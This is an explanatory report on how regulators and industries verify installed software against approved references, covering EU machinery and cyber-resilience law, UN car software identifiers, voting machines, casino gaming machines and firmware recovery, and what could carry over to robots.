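The EU's Machinery Regulation does not bind robot makers until 20 January 2027, and robots sold before then come under the older Machinery Directive. Industry groups have asked for more time. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) warns that companies may interpret the new requirements differently because those requirements have to fit with other new laws. Another industry letter, *Joint industry position*, asks the European Commission to delay the cybersecurity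 requirements until 11 December 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 to align it with the AI Act, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, published on 30 July, still gives January 2027 as the starting date, as does a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment.

### Standards for robot makers

Laws of this kind usually leave the technical details to standards. In *Safety of machinery* (2026), CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, describes a draft European standard, EN 50742, that covers section 1.1.9 and the related parts of section 1.2.1. The standard reached its final draft in 2026, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Its treatment of software identification will matter a great deal to auditors, because a requirement for hashes would make a vague duty specific enough to use.

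ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including fences, tools and sensors. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases in which an attack could affect safety. Companies follow the standard voluntarily unless a contract or national law makes it compulsory. It covers robot design and installation but does not set up a programme for comparing the software on deployed robots with factory hashes.

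Robot arms made by Universal Robots, a Danish company, already offer part of such a comparison by displaying a short checksum of their safety settings. If the installer writes it down on the first day, a technician who later sees a different one knows that the settings have changed. This works well for detecting an accidental change or a colleague's undocumented adjustment. It is weaker against an intruder, because the arm's own software calculates and displays the checksum.

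### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law covering most products that can connect to a network or another device. Under its integrity requirement, as given in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, a product must protect its programs, settings, commands and data against changes "not authorised by the user" and "report on corruptions".

The user's authorisation is a different test from the factory specification. A university that installs its own navigation program on a robot has authorised software that differs from the factory's. The Go1's remote-access service matched the factory's software, but owners had never knowingly approved it. The wording also doesn't specify who should receive the report of a corruption. A warning on the robot's own screen might satisfy it, but would be little help to an operator with 10,000 robots.

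Manufacturers have some freedom in applying this requirement. In the act's introductory notes, the European Union says they should assess the risks, decide which security properties are relevant to their product, and justify leaving any out. It also says that meeting the act's requirements could help them meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, but that they have to demonstrate the overlap.

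Two other parts of the act affect the baseline. Manufacturers should fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They should also release security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. A security-only update changes fewer files than one that also adds features, so the auditor has fewer new hashes to obtain and fewer differences to explain.

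The main obligations of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026. This duty also covers products already on the market, but the other duties apply to older products only if somebody substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Makers have 24 hours to send a first report and 72 hours to send a more detailed one, according to *Nova pravila za strojeve i uređaje* in the Croatian business magazine Lider.

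The reporting duty would apply differently to the Unitree cases if they happened in the EU now. Makris and Finisterre found the UniPwn flaw through research, and makers don't have to report flaws that people discover in good faith and that nobody has maliciously exploited. Unitree claimed that hackers changed programs on customers' Go1 robots, which a maker would have to report as an actively exploited flaw. A maker would also have to report an intruder who put malicious code into its official updates, as happened at SolarWinds. That report could alert operators that the baseline itself was bad, which comparing hashes would not reveal.

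### Who has to check robots in use?

Neither law requires a robot's owner, its maker or an inspector to compare each working robot's software with the factory release at regular intervals. Both mainly regulate what makers sell and how they support it. Lider reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency will not send inspectors to hand out "yellow and red cards", and that the main responsibility lies with makers.

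National governments could go further, because Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect people while machines are being installed or used, provided that the rules do not require changes incompatible with the regulation. A country could require an annual software check on robots that lift heavy loads near workers, for example. EU workplace law already requires employers to have some equipment inspected, such as when wear could make it dangerous, but it was written to address mechanical deterioration and does not require a hash comparison.

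### Software numbers on cars

Cars have a more developed system because makers need official approval for each vehicle type before selling it, and later software updates can change the approved features. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs these updates. It has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis.

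The regulation uses an identifier called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. The software behind a car's steering, for example, has an R79SWIN because Regulation No. 79 covers steering. The system works as follows:

1. The car maker gets approval for the steering system and assigns a number to the software that affects it.
2. The maker keeps a register that lists the software versions belonging to that number, with data for checking their integrity, such as hashes.
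3. Before releasing an update, the maker assesses whether it affects anything that officials approved. If the approval has to change, so does the number.
4. An inspector reads the number from a car and compares it with the approval.

If the car stores the number, anyone with a suitable reader can get it through the standard diagnostic port. The register is for the maker and the authorities that audit it. Some makers do not store the number on the car and instead declare the software versions to the approval authority. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2026 proposal for approval forms to record whether each number is on the vehicle.

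The number makes it easy to find a car that missed an important update. It does not prove that the car's software is genuine, because somebody could alter the steering program without changing the number. Makers have to protect the number against tampering, according to slides by Intecs Solutions (2021), but this only stops people from changing the number itself. An inspector would need the hash in the maker's register to detect the altered program.

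Changing the number less often than the software gives inspectors fewer valid values to check. If a maker releases ten steering updates in a year and only one affects an approved feature, the inspector has two valid numbers to check instead of eleven sets of hashes. The drawback is that the same number covers several different programs.

The scheme is still changing. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) records amendments that took effect on 4 June 2026. Under one interpretation of the amended text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, every approval that a maker assesses while updating cars already on the road needs a number, unless the maker plans no software updates for the system in question. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, officials were also considering a proposal to add software identification to 13 UN regulations, including those on braking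 and steering.

### US voting machines

Election officials in the United States can compare a voting machine's software with a reference copy that its maker does not control alone. The US Election Assistance Commission runs a federal certification programme, which states can choose whether to use. Under the programme, an accredited laboratory examines the source code and compiles it into what officials call the trusted build. The laboratory records the build's hashes, and the commission arranges for a repository to keep a copy.

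To check a voting machine, an official exports its software or reads its storage, calculates the hashes and compares them with those of the trusted build. The federal government's 2005 voting-system guidelines called for a read-only connection through which officials could examine the software without relying on programs installed on the machine. Robots could have the same kind of connection.

In June 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on flaws in the ImageCast X, a touchscreen voting machine made by Dominion. The version that researchers tested showed the hash of its voting application on its own screen, so malicious software could have displayed the correct hash while running something else. CISA said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election.

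The comparison tool can also fail. In 2021, Andrew Appel and Susan Greenhalgh described problems that a Texas examiner had found in hash checks of ES&S voting machines. The company's comparison program could report a match without comparing anything, and in some places the company's own staff had carried out the check for election officials. An operator could detect the first problem by running the tool on a deliberately altered file, which it should always report as a mismatch.

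U.S. federal law does not specify how many voting machines officials must check once the machines are in use. States make their own rules, and some check machines on delivery or before an election. After the November 2020 election, Georgia had a laboratory examine a random sample of machines from six counties. The laboratory reported no sign of tampering, but a sample can easily miss a single altered machine.

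Where voters use paper ballots, election officials can also check the machines without relying on hashes, by counting a sample of the ballots by hand and comparing the result with the machines' totals. The nearest equivalent for a warehouse robot is a ceiling camera that records its movements.

### Casino gaming machines

Casino regulators have compared installed software with approved copies for decades, because a small change to a slot machine's program can be worth a lot of money. The maker submits the program to the regulator's laboratory or an independent one. If the laboratory approves it, the regulator or laboratory keeps the program's signature, which in this industry means a fingerprint such as a hash, not a digital signature.

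An inspector can open the machine, remove the chip or disk that holds the program and put it in a separate reader. On newer machines, the inspector can instead connect a verification device to a port. The inspector then compares the program's fingerprint with the approved one and may put a numbered seal over the compartment. A broken seal at the next visit shows that somebody has opened the machine, even if the program still matches.

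The number of gaming machines that inspectors check depends on the jurisdiction. They may check a machine when a casino installs it, at random on the casino floor, or after an unusually large win. Illinois requires all gaming terminals in bars and restaurants to connect to a central system that gives the regulator auditing information.

The best-known failure involved Ronald Harris, an engineer who tested gaming software for the Nevada Gaming Control Board. In the early 1990s he used his access to rig slot machines to pay out after a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. A single employee who can both change a robot's software and approve its hashes would pose the same danger.

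Approved software can also contain malicious code from the start. Eddie Tipton, who was responsible for information security at an association of US lotteries, hid code in a program that drew winning numbers, making the results predictable on certain dates. The program had passed an outside laboratory's examination. As at SolarWinds, comparing the program with its approved copy would have found no difference.

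In other cases nobody changed the software, so every affected machine could have passed an inspection. In 2014, casinos in the United States found that players were filming slot machines with their phones to work out when the machines were likely to pay. The players had learned to predict the random number generator in an older model.

These cases don't give a detection rate. Tampering that the inspections missed may never have been discovered, and knowing that inspectors could open a machine may have deterred people from altering it.

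### Firmware that can repair itself

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), also known as SP 800-193, covers what a computer should do about corrupted firmware as well as how to find it. The guidelines are for PCs, servers and their components, and following them is voluntary. They divide the work into three parts:

- **Protection:** the device accepts only authenticated firmware updates and guards its critical settings.
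- **Detection:** a trusted part of the device checks whether firmware or critical settings have become corrupted.
- **Recovery:** the device restores them from a trusted copy.

Each part needs its own root of trust. If the main firmware performed the recovery, an intruder who had altered that firmware could block the recovery.

The guidelines also allow a small component to depend on a larger one for some of these functions. A robot's main computer could therefore restore a corrupted joint controller from a protected copy if the controller's permanent loading program was intact.

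A humanoid robot should sit down before it restarts for a repair because, unlike a server, it could hurt someone if it restarted while standing. It should also save a copy of the corrupted firmware before an automatic repair overwrites it.

### What would carry over to robots

Several features of these schemes would work on robots with little change. None has a record of catching tampering on robots, so the table describes what they could contribute.

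| Feature | Where it exists now | What it could do for robots |
|---|---|---|
| An outside laboratory compiles the software and holds the reference copy | US voting machines | Stop a maker from quietly changing the reference values |
| A read-only port or separate reader | Voting and gaming machines | Prevent altered software from reporting a false hash |
| A number for each approved safety function | Cars | Show quickly which robots missed an important update |
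| Numbered seals | Gaming machines | Reveal that somebody opened a compartment |
| A protected copy for recovery | PCs and servers | Restore a joint controller without replacing it |

Seals would be less reliable on robots than they are in casinos. A technician may open a robot every few weeks to replace a worn part, and bumps outdoors could break the seals on a delivery robot. The operator would need to record every seal replacement, or a broken seal would soon stop being useful evidence of tampering.

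Outside approval of every release depends even more on software changing rarely. If a laboratory needed three months to examine each release and a robot maker issued one every month, the newest approved version would always be about three releases behind. If one of those releases fixed a flaw like UniPwn, robots that waited for approval would stay open to attack.

A hands-on inspection also requires an inspector to find the machine and take it out of use. Slot machines stay in known places and voting machines spend most of the year in storage, but a robot may be at a distant customer site or in use around the clock. Its operator would have to rely mainly on remote attestation, with hands-on checks when the robot comes in for repair.

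Outside approval could be practical if the maker put the speed, force and working-area limits in a small safety controller separate from the rest of the software. A laboratory would examine the controller's program and keep its hash. This program might change only once a year. The maker could still update navigation and speech every month under its own signed list, as long as those updates could not override the limits.
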